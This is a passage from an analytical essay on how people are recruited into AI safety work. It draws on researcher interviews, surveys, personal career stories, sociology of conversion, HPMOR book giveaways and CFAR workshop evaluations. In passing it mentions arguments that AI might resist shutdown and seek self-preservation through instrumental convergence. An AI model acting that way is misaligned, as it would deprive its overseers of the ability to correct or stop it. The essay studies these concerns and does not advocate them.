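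These people had chosen to hear a talk about a book with an alarming title, and most were worried before it began. The study had no comparison group, people answered immediately after the talk, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Still, the result for newcomers suggests that the argument has more effect the first time people hear it properly than when they hear it again, and many readers first hear it properly through rationality writing.

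The most encouraging results came from Vael Gates's 97 individual interviews with AI researchers in early 2022, in which Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that AI might pursue the wrong goals and resist shutdown. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that five or six months later 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean they were persuaded. Gates also wrote that the response rate was very low, which biased the sample towards "friendly" people.

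Some interviewees objected that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or would catch faults by testing systems before release. Others pointed out that people's goals also conflict, and society copes. A person could hold any of these opinions without neglecting scope or dismissing the argument as absurd, so essays on bias would not answer them. The reasons people gave for not working on the problem are closer to what the essays cover. Several felt that it wasn't theirs to solve, and many assumed that companies or governments were already handling it, much like the people who ignored the smoke.

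Gates also ran a small reading study with Burns, in which 28 machine-learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety. According to *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, they preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers. Their least favorite was a talk that people in effective altruism tend to admire, on existential risk from power-seeking AI. The researchers often complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear, and wanted evidence from real systems. The study measured whether they liked and agreed with the pieces, not whether the pieces changed their minds. But researchers with these tastes would probably not enjoy the Sequences, which are long, philosophical and full of thought experiments.

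### Four other explanations

Even if many readers of rationality writing worry about AI, the lessons about bias may not be the reason. The writing could attract people of a certain temperament, make them trust its author, give them a vocabulary, or simply mention AI often. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Lessons about bias | People who learn them become easier to persuade about AI and other neglected dangers, whoever makes the case |
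| Temperament | The same people would worry about AI without the essays, and giving the essays to random people would do little |
| Trust in the author | Readers adopt his other unusual opinions too, and a stranger's version of the argument moves them less |
| Vocabulary | Teaching people the terms makes them more concerned, even without the essays on bias |
| Frequent mention | Concern rises with exposure, and news stories work as well as essays |

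Temperament probably explains a good deal, apart from the statistical problem of selection. In the 2023 debates, the two sides differed in how much they trusted long theoretical arguments, and they still differed after weeks of discussion. Some early reviewers of the project guessed that the concerned participants were also more open to new experiences, though nobody tested this. *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, a short personal note, makes a similar guess, that even a slight interest in AI safety requires a mind that can take cryonics and puzzles about consciousness seriously. Such a person may enjoy the Sequences and worry about AI for the same reason.

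Trust also matters for some readers. In *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (2018), LessWrong user Raemon describes reading the Sequences and finding the arguments about AI reasonable, but also like "clever-sounding things a smart person could say to make anything sound plausible". It took him five years to become someone who could consider the subject seriously. He gives two reasons for expecting powerful AI soon. One is real progress, such as the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero. The other, he admits with some embarrassment, is that intelligent people he respects expect it, though he thinks they might all be copying one another.

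But trust can't explain why LessWrong users ranked pandemics above AI in the 2012 census. The lessons fit that result better, because someone who learns to take neglected dangers seriously has no special reason to start with AI.

The evidence that learning AI safety terms makes people worry is weaker than it looks. Field found that experts who didn't know the terms were less concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He concluded that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms, and about 9% of his sample worked in AI safety, where they would need them. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that systems with different goals will seek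 some of the same things, such as self-preservation) explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

Of the possible explanations, frequent mention of AI risk has the least support. In Travis M.'s survey, people who said they knew more about AI were no more worried than others. At Harvard, people who had read a lot about the danger gave about the same estimates before the talk as those who had read little. Both samples are limited, since the first included hardly any experts and the second consisted largely of people who were already interested. Still, if repetition alone produced concern, at least one of the samples should have shown the effect.

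An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers could give half of a large group ten essays on bias and the other half ten on history, then give half of each group an unsigned argument about AI. If the lessons matter, the argument should have more effect on those who read about bias, perhaps raising concern by 10 percentage points instead of 4. If trust matters, signing the argument with the bias essayist's name should widen the difference between the two groups. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. For now, the most likely explanation is a mixture, in which the essays attract people who are willing to follow long arguments, and the lessons and the writer's reputation then help persuade some of them.

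### Readers who were not persuaded

People who read the arguments and reject them seldom write about it, but a few have. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) wrote that he wanted to give weight to his gut feeling. He thought he might do better to trust his unease about the case than the reasons he could give for that unease. A person who can't find the mistake in a long argument may still be right to suspect one, particularly if he has seen other clever arguments fail, though a strict reader of the Sequences might call this motivated reasoning. Sempere also said he was largely arguing with his past self, so he had presumably once been more convinced.

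A data scientist in Finland has described at greater length how she failed to form an opinion about AI risk. She had studied machine learning before she heard about it from her local effective altruism group, and had found AI useful but limited. At first she decided that the real problem was people misusing AI. Then she told herself that she wasn't talented enough to work on AI safety, so her opinion didn't matter. Later she noticed that pandemics from laboratory accidents seemed much more likely to her than an AI disaster, and that she knew nothing about biology, so she wondered whether she believed only in the dangers she didn't understand.

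She eventually read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and another book on the subject, and took a course on AI safety, but still had no settled view. Another reader, also interested in effective altruism, told her that *Superintelligence* had convinced them almost immediately.

She was reasoning well by the standards of the essays, since she had noticed several of her own excuses and given them up. But she also realised that she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, partly because she liked the group and didn't want to disagree with it. She decided that she didn't understand why other people believed in the danger, so she planned to have more personal conversations with them, in which she could say what she really thought.

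## What do personal contacts and groups add to the reading?

A book or blog can convince people that AI is dangerous, but those who then change their work usually credit people they met, and the invitations, job leads and grants that followed. Sociologists have found something similar in religious and political movements, where believers often did little until they had close ties to people already taking part. It is less clear how many of the people who change careers after joining a group would have done so anyway.

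### Nine people's routes into the field

Alongside the 2023 funder survey, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes the stories of nine people who now work on AI risk. Asya Bergal, who wrote the essay, collected these stories separately from the survey. She chose people whose work she thinks is valuable and asked how they had come to do it and what had mattered most. She used the AI model Claude to summarise eight of the stories. She admits to some cherry-picking, and she was arguing for more of the programmes that these people praise. Her examples can show how people come to change their work, but not how often they do.

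Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the MATS fellowship, read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school. He didn't expect powerful AI soon until around 2020, when he came across the idea again through effective altruism. He was then doing a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland, where he helped run the EA group. His main worry moved from climate change to nuclear winter, and then to AI after he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. He took an online course in AI safety, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations, and joined the pilot of MATS. In 2022 he went to Icecone, a workshop on AI risk in Berkeley. While doing research at MATS, he sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme, and the organisers invited him to join them.

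Kidd ranked the influences on his career. Here they are in roughly the order in which they happened:

| Step | What he says it gave him | His rank |
|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | The idea of "heroic responsibility", and a way to LessWrong, the Sequences and Alexander's blog | 4 |
| University EA group | AI safety as a subject, a method for comparing causes, people whose values he shared, practice in running projects | 1 |
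| *The Precipice* | The conviction that AI was the most pressing danger and that he should work on it now | 2 |
| Failed application to a research organisation | Knowledge of several researchers' ideas | 6 |
| MATS online reading group | Knowledge of leading safety researchers' work, and the push to go to Berkeley | 5 |
| Icecone | A trip from Australia, meetings with experts and funders, the confidence to expand MATS | 3 |
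| MATS research phase | Time to think and read | 7 |

His first exposure came through HPMOR, *The Precipice* convinced him years later, and he entered the field through MATS and the workshop. He credits the university group with introducing him to AI safety, although he had already read LessWrong at school. Presumably he had found AI safety interesting as an idea on LessWrong, and the group led him to see it as something a person like him might work on.

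Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, also took years to act on what he had read. He found LessWrong through HPMOR at 14, went to ESPR, the summer programme on rationality, at 17 or 18, and made friends in the EA group at Cambridge. He still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". In his second year, a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours left him thinking that he could try AI safety work without committing his life to it. He also got introductions to people who did the work, some of whom he already knew but had never got round to asking. After turning down a trading firm, he spent a year on three internships. He doesn't think much of the research he produced, but by the end he could see "realistic job options".

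Marius Hobbhahn needed money to start research on AI safety. Someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, and he chose his later degrees to prepare for safety work. He began the research in 2022, when a charitable fund gave him a grant. The grant addressed his worries about income and a stable career, and he was encouraged that a stranger would bet on him. He then went through MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

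Max Nadeau and Adam Kaufman had both thought about the dangers of advanced AI before university, but Nadeau didn't know anyone was working on them, and Kaufman assumed the technology wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. Both found the AI safety community at Harvard. At a retreat, Nadeau met someone who offered him a job teaching on a programming course at Redwood Research, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed in the Bay Area for six weeks instead of the three days he had planned.

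All nine credit a person, group or programme, but only Nanda and Kidd mention rationality writing. Hobbhahn and Gabriel Wu, who now works at OpenAI, each received a book about extinction risks when he arrived at university, but neither names it among his most important influences. Bergal chose people who had entered the field in the previous five years, and many of them entered before 2023. Their stories, like the funder's survey, may therefore overstate the role effective altruism plays now.

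### From the forum to the shared office

Many people agree with a cause but never act on it. The sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a Dutch town before a large demonstration against nuclear missiles in 1983. About three-quarters of residents sympathised with the protest, but about 4% went. Nobody seems to have published such figures for AI safety, but the stories show what newcomers get from each part of the network and where they might stop.

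An online forum provides information at any hour and lets people who write well build a reputation. On LessWrong, according to *From paperclips to bombs*, moderators manually check every newcomer's first contribution. Members then vote on posts, and votes from people with a better record count for more. A student in a town with no AI researchers can become known this way to people who hire. But most readers of any forum never post, and nobody notices when they stop reading. Bergal suspects that people who engage only online tend to treat the subject as abstract, and that meeting others at the same stage makes a career change seem possible.

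Local meetups provide company, require no application and suit people who have left university, but outside a few cities they are unlikely to include anyone who can offer a job. A person could attend for years, accept the argument about AI and keep her old job because her friends have done the same. There is little evidence on how many people do this, and Rose's detailed analysis of groups in the 2020 funder survey left out rationality, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex meetups.

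University groups add regular meetings and older students who check on newcomers. When Wu arrived at Harvard, seven to ten people met every week in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity. Members kept reminding him to apply for opportunities, and he thinks he might not have continued otherwise. He later ran Harvard's AI safety group. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker, became interested through arguments with friends in Oxford's EA group, and applied for a summer fellowship because someone there suggested it. Some students never attend a meeting. Aric Floyd knew the leaders of Stanford's group but had no time for it until they personally asked him to help with a project.

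At a retreat, students and professionals stay in the same house for a few days. Kaufman thinks he probably owes his job at Redwood to a conversation in a hot tub with its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris. Floyd thought the amount spent on each guest at the Icecone retreat was "kind of absurd", but took it as a sign that the organisers really wanted him to think about AI. He left persuaded that the danger was serious, though less convinced by theoretical research. Retreats often depend on invitations, so they are of little use to readers who haven't met an organiser.

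Conferences offer many more introductions, but each is brief. The comparison of people who did and didn't attend the 2023 Australian conference found no clear effect on attitudes to AI risk. This is weak evidence against the value of introductions, because they can help someone who is already convinced find work without changing her opinions. However, a newcomer may also meet many people at a conference and contact none of them afterwards.

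The last step is usually a fellowship or a desk near people who work on AI safety, and few applicants are accepted. MATS had about 18 applicants for each place in summer 2026. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, houses several safety organisations and brings in visiting researchers. Wu counts the chance to visit it among his main influences. Rachel Weinberg, who founded a conference called The Curve, doubts she would have felt qualified to start it if she hadn't lived in the Bay Area. People who can't move there, or can't live on a temporary grant, may stop at this point even though they are convinced of the risk and able to do the work.

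People who leave one path sometimes stay in the field. Weinberg, who had helped run retreats and a conference, took a semester off to study AI safety. She decided that research didn't interest her, worked as a web developer for a while, and then went back to running events. She, Kidd and Floyd now bring other people in. *Now what*, an essay on LessWrong, compares the reasoning behind such careers to a pyramid scheme, in which each recruiter doubles her impact by finding two more people like herself. The reasoning works only if most of the recruits eventually do something other than recruit.

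### Why four universities get so much of the credit

In the 2020 funder survey, 155 of the 217 respondents had had some contact with a local or university group, and they mentioned 66 groups in total. Rose added up the points each group received from respondents' ratings, first counting all respondents equally and then using the advisers' weights.

| Groups | Share of all group credit, equal weights | Share with advisers' weights |
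|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

These four universities may have had unusually good groups, or they may admit more of the students the field wants. Suppose one university has 200 students willing and able to work on AI risk, and another has 20. If a group at each brings in 5% of them, the first group produces ten recruits and the second produces one, even though the groups are equally effective. A funder would still want a group at the first university, but copying its methods at the second wouldn't produce ten recruits there.

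Groups at top-15 universities received 88% of the credit that went to university groups. Admissions clearly explain part of this, since 61% of respondents had studied at one of those universities. The rest may be because these groups were better or because students elsewhere had no group to join. The advisers who nominated people for the survey may also have met many of them through the well-known groups.

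Student ability can't easily explain the differences among the top 15 universities. Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received nearly four-fifths of the credit within that group, though the other 11 also have very strong students. Their groups had a head start over some of the others, which didn't begin until 2016 or later. Oxford also had the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism nearby, and Stanford is close to the Bay Area's rationalists and AI companies. A newer group might make up for its late start over time, but it can't easily get people and organisations like these nearby.

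A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. A student who starts an AI safety group is already interested, so the group can't have recruited her, although running it may have taught her a lot, as it did Kidd. Rose also points out that the respondents were probably a small fraction of each group's members. The rest may have lost interest or gone to work on global poverty.

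Kaufman and Wu both thought Harvard's AI safety group had made a real difference to them. Kaufman imagined that without it he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". Nobody seems to have tested such beliefs, but a researcher could compare how many graduates of each university entered the field before and after its group began with the numbers from similar universities that had no group in those years.

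### Friends first, belief later

Sociologists studied how people join unusual movements long before AI safety existed. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a small religious group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world by 1967. The researchers observed the group closely from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, their families and people who had lost interest. They counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

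They concluded that conversion required seven conditions. Before meeting the group, a convert had felt lasting distress, looked for religious answers to it and come to see herself as a seeker. She then met the group at a turning point, grew close to a member, had no strong outside ties to hold her back, and finally spent a lot of time with believers. Friendship often came before belief, and conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

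Lofland and Stark also separated "verbal converts", who sincerely professed the belief, from "total converts", who gave their time and money to it. The programmer who believes AI is dangerous but stays at her payments company resembles a verbal convert. In the religious group, five early followers professed belief for many months without doing much about it. They became active only after the group's leader moved in with two of them, close to the homes of two others. A newly married student, by contrast, left for his wife's sake while still thinking the message was probably true, and lost his belief only months later. AI safety resembles the religious group in how people join, which has no bearing on whether their beliefs are true.

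*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested these ideas on a Buddhist movement in America. Snow spent a year and a half among its members, partly undercover, and interviewed 15 of the most committed. The paper also analysed 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper and found that existing relationships had brought in 82% of the people in that sample. In the 2020 funder survey, a personal contact played some part in the first exposure of 36% of respondents. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that writing introduces a larger share of people to AI safety than it did to this Buddhist movement.

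The evidence did not support most of the seven conditions. Converts reported many problems in their earlier lives, but surveys found many similar problems among ordinary Americans. Snow and Phillips argued that people reinterpret their past after converting and see problems that hadn't seemed important at the time. An AI safety researcher who remembers HPMOR as the start of their path to the field could be doing the same. Members also kept their outside friendships, which often became stronger. Only close ties with members and frequent contact with them still seemed necessary.

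In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion* (1984), Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies, reached the same conclusion, and recommended giving up the search for a single sequence that fits every group. They warned that the studies used different definitions and tended to treat everyone in a group as if they had joined in the same way. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Lofland himself had by then heavily revised the model.

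One of the ten groups, a UFO group, looked like an exception because its recruits rarely made close friends in it before joining. Snow and Phillips replied that these people had held its general world view for years and were only finding a new place to pursue it. Someone who has read the Sequences for five years and then applies to a safety laboratory where she knows nobody may be in a similar position. Balch, who observed the UFO group while posing as a member, found that people learned to act like believers whatever they privately thought. Similarly, a job in AI safety doesn't prove that someone is concerned about AI, because some people take it for the salary or the technical problems.

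### Comparing those who went with those who stayed home

A study that looks only at converts can't show what set them apart from people who nearly joined. The sociologist Doug McAdam was able to compare the two groups for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that brought mostly white, Northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters. The campaign was dangerous, and three civil rights workers were murdered early that summer. McAdam used the original application forms to compare 720 participants with 241 applicants who withdrew.

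The applicants who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had more and closer ties to other participants than those who stayed at home. McAdam, quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages*, concluded that the volunteers were hardly more committed to the project than those who stayed. Their ties put them in a better position to act. This is good evidence that belief alone doesn't explain who takes part. But the friendships weren't randomly assigned, and students with activist friends may have differed in ways that an application form doesn't reveal.

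Later researchers studied which ties matter. Passy (2001) distinguished between networks that shape a person's identity and networks that connect her to an opportunity. Nanda's friends at Cambridge mostly helped shape identity, while Kaufman's hot-tub conversation provided a connection to an opportunity. *Social networks and political participation* (2008) used the Citizen Participation Study, an American survey, and found little evidence that close friends recruit activists better than acquaintances do. It also found that people who knew each other through a civic association were especially effective at recruiting each other to protests. If that holds for AI safety, someone from a weekly reading group may be more persuasive than an old school friend.

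A year later, *How strong are strong ties* (2009) drew a different conclusion from the same survey. An invitation from someone close roughly doubled the chance that a person of high social and economic status would agree to protest, but made no difference among people of low status. The paper suggested that both groups felt the pull of friendship, but only the better-off had the means to act on it. Two analyses of one dataset shouldn't settle the matter, but the second may help explain the results for elite universities. Nadeau, Kaufman and Weinberg all took time off from their studies to pursue AI safety, which is easier for a student who has savings and can return to a famous university.

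Most of this research concerns people who received invitations. Stefaan Walgrave, a political scientist who has studied the people who send them, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that his colleagues had largely neglected the senders. The stories of AI safety recruits are also incomplete, because they include the friend whose suggestion worked but not the students who heard the same suggestion and chose other careers.

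### An outside view of the community

Most accounts of how people enter AI safety come from insiders. One exception is a 2024 ethnographic study by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They argued that effective altruists, people concerned with the distant future, and extinction-risk researchers had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. According to a project summary from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they examined four activities that hold the community together: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

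On episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed said the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking organisation, to see who did AI safety work. Many recruits had studied computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. They read some of the community's blogs, then many of the same books, including *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism. Four of Bergal's nine people mention one of these books, so Ahmed, an unsympathetic outsider, and Bergal, an enthusiastic funder, describe much the same reading list. Ahmed also described researchers building on one another's forum posts very quickly, without waiting for peer review. Newcomers can therefore join in early, but their first readers will mostly be people who share their assumptions.

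The study describes how the community works, but doesn't measure how many people each activity recruits or what those people would have done otherwise. Starting from a large funder also biases the study towards organisations with grants and away from people who read alone. The funder surveys share this bias. The team also began its research before ChatGPT brought in many newcomers who had never heard of effective altruism.

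Ahmed openly criticised institutions for falling for "hype" and called the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt. Her scepticism usefully balances Bergal's enthusiasm, but explaining how a belief spreads doesn't show that it is wrong. Researchers who dismiss the danger are also influenced by teachers, colleagues and books. The claim that the communities have merged may also be too strong. Kidd and Nanda passed through both rationality writing and EA groups, but Nadeau and Kaufman were thinking about dangerous AI before they met anyone from either community.

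## Does outreach through rationality writing and workshops recruit people at a reasonable cost?

Giving away rationality books costs so little that it could be worthwhile if one recipient in several thousand entered AI safety because of the book, but nobody has measured whether even that many do. Workshops cost far more per person, and the evidence suggests that they mostly helped people who already knew about AI risk to act on it.

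### Harry Potter for young mathematicians

In early 2019 Mikhail Yagudin applied for $28,000 on behalf of EA Russia to give printed copies of HPMOR to contestants at two mathematics olympiads. About 200 sets would go to the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv that spring, and about 450 to the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg. Each set of four hardcover volumes, some 2,000 pages, would cost about $43.

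He applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives donors' money to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also ran LessWrong, supported the application in the fund's *April 2019* grant report. He wrote that many of the community's best people, including some of the fund's own team, had joined after feeling a deep connection to the book. Like the funder surveys, such a list counts only successes. He also thought the story was unusually good at teaching scientific thinking, because its characters make predictions and drop ideas that fail, and readers can work out the plot from the clues. He thought Olympiad contestants were ideal readers because they are very able and most haven't yet chosen a university.

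Habryka was least sure about the team, because he didn't know Yagudin. He was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC, the summer programme for mathematically gifted students, and with the people who had printed HPMOR in Russian. But Mikhail Samin, who led the Russian printing, later denied any such coordination.

Habryka also posted his reasons on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected that the grant lacked evidence. The reader argued that if the aim was to bring contestants into effective altruism, a book about it would be cheaper and more relevant, and a link to a Peter Singer talk would be free. Winners of a mathematics contest also seemed to need less help with reasoning than almost anyone, if that was what the grant was meant to teach. The reader thought that newcomers who learned of the grant would doubt the movement's claim to use money carefully.

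Habryka replied that he did not want to recruit contestants into the movement, and that it would be wrong to try to persuade schoolchildren to join. He wanted them to think better and to think about the long-term future. The olympiad organisers had read HPMOR and were happy to offer it as a prize, but he doubted that contestants would welcome a book about effective altruism as much. His time at SPARC had made him confident that olympiad students lacked some of the skills the novel teaches. Another defender of the grant remembered fellow students at Oxford who could calculate very well but couldn't apply the mathematics to practical problems.

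Yagudin's aims were closer to recruitment. In his application he wrote that the books would let the EA or rationalist communities "establish initial contact" with about 650 gifted students. He planned to add a leaflet, hoping that it and the summer camps would make up for how little the novel says about effective altruism. A contestant who learned to reason better and became a number theorist would be at least a partial success by Habryka's standard, but a failure if the goal was to bring people into AI safety.

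Readers also disagreed about whether to send the whole novel. Some thought an unrequested two-kilogram set would put people off, and suggested sending a booklet of the first chapters instead. Habryka had lent his own printed set to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the story from a link. He had less success with the booklets. His experience is very little evidence, but nobody in the discussion offered anything stronger.

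A private donor paid for the books instead of the fund, because the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, was still checking this one when the money was due. The pandemic then disrupted the second half of the plan. The IMO (2020) announced that contestants would sit the September contest remotely, at supervised exam centres, so nobody could hand out prizes in St Petersburg. Samin, who had no part in the grant, has said that the recipients should have returned most of the money. There seems to be no public account of how many contestants received a set or what they thought of it. The contestants from Kyiv are now in their twenties, so someone could still survey them.

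### Samin's 21,000 sets

Samin's own project was much larger and used no effective altruism grants to print the books. After a crowdfunding campaign, he printed 21,000 three-volume sets of HPMOR in Russian and sent about 11,000 to backers. In December 2022 his team began offering free sets to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry. The team sent sets only to students who asked for them, and often included a book about AI or other threats to humanity. By 2025 about 1,500 current and former students had received a set, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and computer science.

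Delivery costs about $5 a set within Russia and $40 to $100 abroad. When the crowdfunded money ran out, Samin's team spent about 2.2 million roubles of their own. They also sent 2,126 sets to libraries that had requested them.

Samin expected students to read the novel, lend it to friends and adopt some of its values. His team would then email them about effective altruism and particular causes, and some would get involved. The first part of the plan went well, but his team sent almost none of the emails. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (2025), Samin wrote that the only follow-up had been an email to those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows. He had no time to do more, and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy.

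Samin asked for someone who spoke Russian and understood AI risk to take over the list. He thought most researchers who fit that description would do more good by picking out promising medallists and offering them a call than by doing their usual research. One reader said this "screams 'cult tactic'". Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about the problem and be able to work on it if they decided to.

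His main evidence that the novel works is that, in his experience, nearly everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. This may well be true, since the novel and the Sequences were available in Russian early and other material on AI risk was scarcer. Two former IMO medallists in the discussion disagreed about the plan. One, who had come to AI safety partly through HPMOR ten years earlier, thought the plan was very sensible. The other doubted both that medallists were a useful audience and that the novel was worth giving to future researchers.

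In May 2026 the team published recipients' ratings in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* (2026). More than half of those who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. The ratings may not be representative, because these students had asked for the books, some after already reading the story online, and those who gave up early had little reason to send a score. The ratings also measure enjoyment of the story, not concern about AI. A student can love the story without encountering the argument about AI, or encounter it later and reject it. The team has the students' contact details, so it could ask how worried they are about AI and whether they have considered working on it.

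### What an additional entrant costs

A project's cost per additional entrant depends on what it spends, how many people it reaches and how much it changes their chances of entering the field:

cost per additional entrant = total cost ÷ (people reached × rise in the chance of entering)

The last term is the counterfactual effect, so an olympiad winner who would have gone into AI safety anyway adds nothing to it.

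For Samin's project, delivering 1,500 sets at $5 each costs $7,500. Someone planning a similar project would also have to pay for printing and organisers' time. Assuming $15 to print each set and $30,000 for the organisers, the total is $60,000. The rise in chance is also an assumption:

| Rise in chance | Additional entrants among 1,500 | Cost of each, delivery only | Cost of each, all assumed costs |
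|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | $500 | $4,000 |

The highest estimate is 800 times the lowest. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much the book raises a reader's chance of entering the field, on which there is almost no evidence. The two Atlas fellows provide little, because a teenage fellowship isn't a job in AI safety. If both end up in the field and one would have entered it anyway, the project has gained one person from them, at a cost of $7,500 or $60,000. The number of people reached is also uncertain. If 500 of the 1,500 had read the novel before they asked for it, the books went to only 1,000 new readers, and each entrant cost 50% more.

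Whether these prices are reasonable depends on how much an entrant is worth. The 2020 funder survey offers a rough benchmark, because its advisers nominated only people they would give up a $150,000 donation to keep in the field. If an entrant is worth $150,000, Samin's project, at a cost of $60,000, would break even by raising the average student's chance of entering the field by 1 in 3,750. The 2019 grant would have needed an increase of about 1 in 3,500.

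Effects that small are plausible. Habryka wrote that hundreds of thousands of people had read HPMOR. If 300,000 have read it and, as a guess, 100 of them joined the field because of it, the rate is one in 3,000. Olympiad winners might be more likely than other readers to enter a technical field, but many people given a 2,000-page novel won't finish it. There are too few medallists for a trial to detect so small an effect.

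The decision about the remaining books is easier because they have already been printed. Samin's team had about 5,500 sets left in May 2026. Sending them all out within Russia would cost about $27,500, which would pay for itself at an effect of only 1 in 30,000.

Following up with earlier recipients may still be better value than finding new ones. Suppose someone spends two hours on each of 60 international medallists, at $100 an hour, and raises each one's chance of entering the field by one percentage point. That would cost $12,000 and add an average of 0.6 entrants, or $20,000 per entrant. These numbers are also invented, but a caller can at least find out quickly whether a student is interested.

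### From rationality workshops to AI workshops

CFAR took a more expensive approach. Its early programmes in 2012 included a class or two on AI safety. One of its leaders later recalled that CFAR then dropped the subject from its official teaching, but that it still influenced her decisions about whom to admit and what to teach. For instance, she wanted the course to cover Bayesian reasoning because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI.

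CFAR made this aim public in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (December 2016), announcing that it would concentrate on reasoning about AI. It hoped to reach students in effective altruism who were choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works in a subject as confusing as AI safety. CFAR called the approach "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures how accurate someone's forecasts are, so CFAR meant that it would improve people's judgement rather than spread a message. One commenter worried that the new focus would do the opposite, because participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's view that AI safety was important.

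In 2018 CFAR and MIRI began running workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). According to CFAR (2019), these took up about a third of its staff time, while the total number of workshop days stayed roughly constant.

CFAR's earlier study of participants measured mostly personal outcomes. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* reports that a year after the workshop, participants' conscientiousness had risen by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 59th percentile of the group, and their neuroticism had fallen by 0.17. These are respectable changes for about four days' teaching, if the workshop caused them, but they don't show whether anyone changed careers.

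CFAR's 2017 evaluation came closer to that question. CFAR asked its 894 alumni whether the workshops had increased their good effect on the world, and if so how. Staff then read the answers and counted a person only if her current path looked valuable, it was much better than her old one, and CFAR had played a significant part in the change. By this standard, 159 people qualified, or 18%:

| Main kind of work | People |
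|---|---|
| Donating money | 32 |
| Preparing for a career in technical AI safety | 28 |
| Other effective altruism careers | 27 |
| Working at EA or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR, SPARC or its European counterpart, ESPR | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

About half the alumni never answered, and CFAR counted them as unchanged unless it learned otherwise, which could make the total too low. But CFAR's staff were judging their own success, and CFAR deserves less than full credit for changes in which it played a "significant part". The count also leaves out anyone whom a workshop led into less valuable work.

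The staff also interviewed and profiled 22 alumni who seemed especially valuable. To discourage polite thanks, they asked what the "counterfactual you" who had never met CFAR would be doing. This made it natural for alumni to say they would be doing well anyway. Twelve of the 22 worked directly on AI safety. All twelve had known about AI risk before they attended, and it was already a major focus for eight.

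These twelve people had all heard about AI risk before the workshop, and it probably wasn't what convinced most of them. Benya Fallenstein, for example, had already done research with MIRI while at the University of Vienna. MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she couldn't bring herself to leave her doctorate. After a workshop in July 2013, a CFAR staff member helped her work out what felt so bad about leaving. She saw that she could fix those problems and went to work for MIRI, where she became one of its leading researchers. Helping one person who is already concerned about AI risk make such a career change could justify the cost of many workshops.

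The 15 people at MIRI and the 28 preparing for technical careers make up about 5% of the alumni. If half of them would have done the same without CFAR, the workshops raised the average participant's chance of entering the field by 2.4 percentage points. If each place cost CFAR $3,000 after fees, an invented figure, the cost is $125,000 per additional entrant, just below the benchmark. If three-quarters would have done the same anyway, the cost is $250,000, well above it. Many of the 28 did not yet have a job in the field, so even $125,000 may be too low.

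CFAR's special programmes on AI, including a summer fellowship with MIRI, seemed to do better than its ordinary workshops. Staff rated the size of each alumnus's improvement from 0.1 to 10. The AI programmes scored 3.7 times as high per participant as the workshops when staff gave full credit to every programme a person attended, and 2.9 times as high when they credited only the first. However, participants in the AI programmes were more interested in AI from the start, and CFAR acknowledged that such predictors may not be causes.

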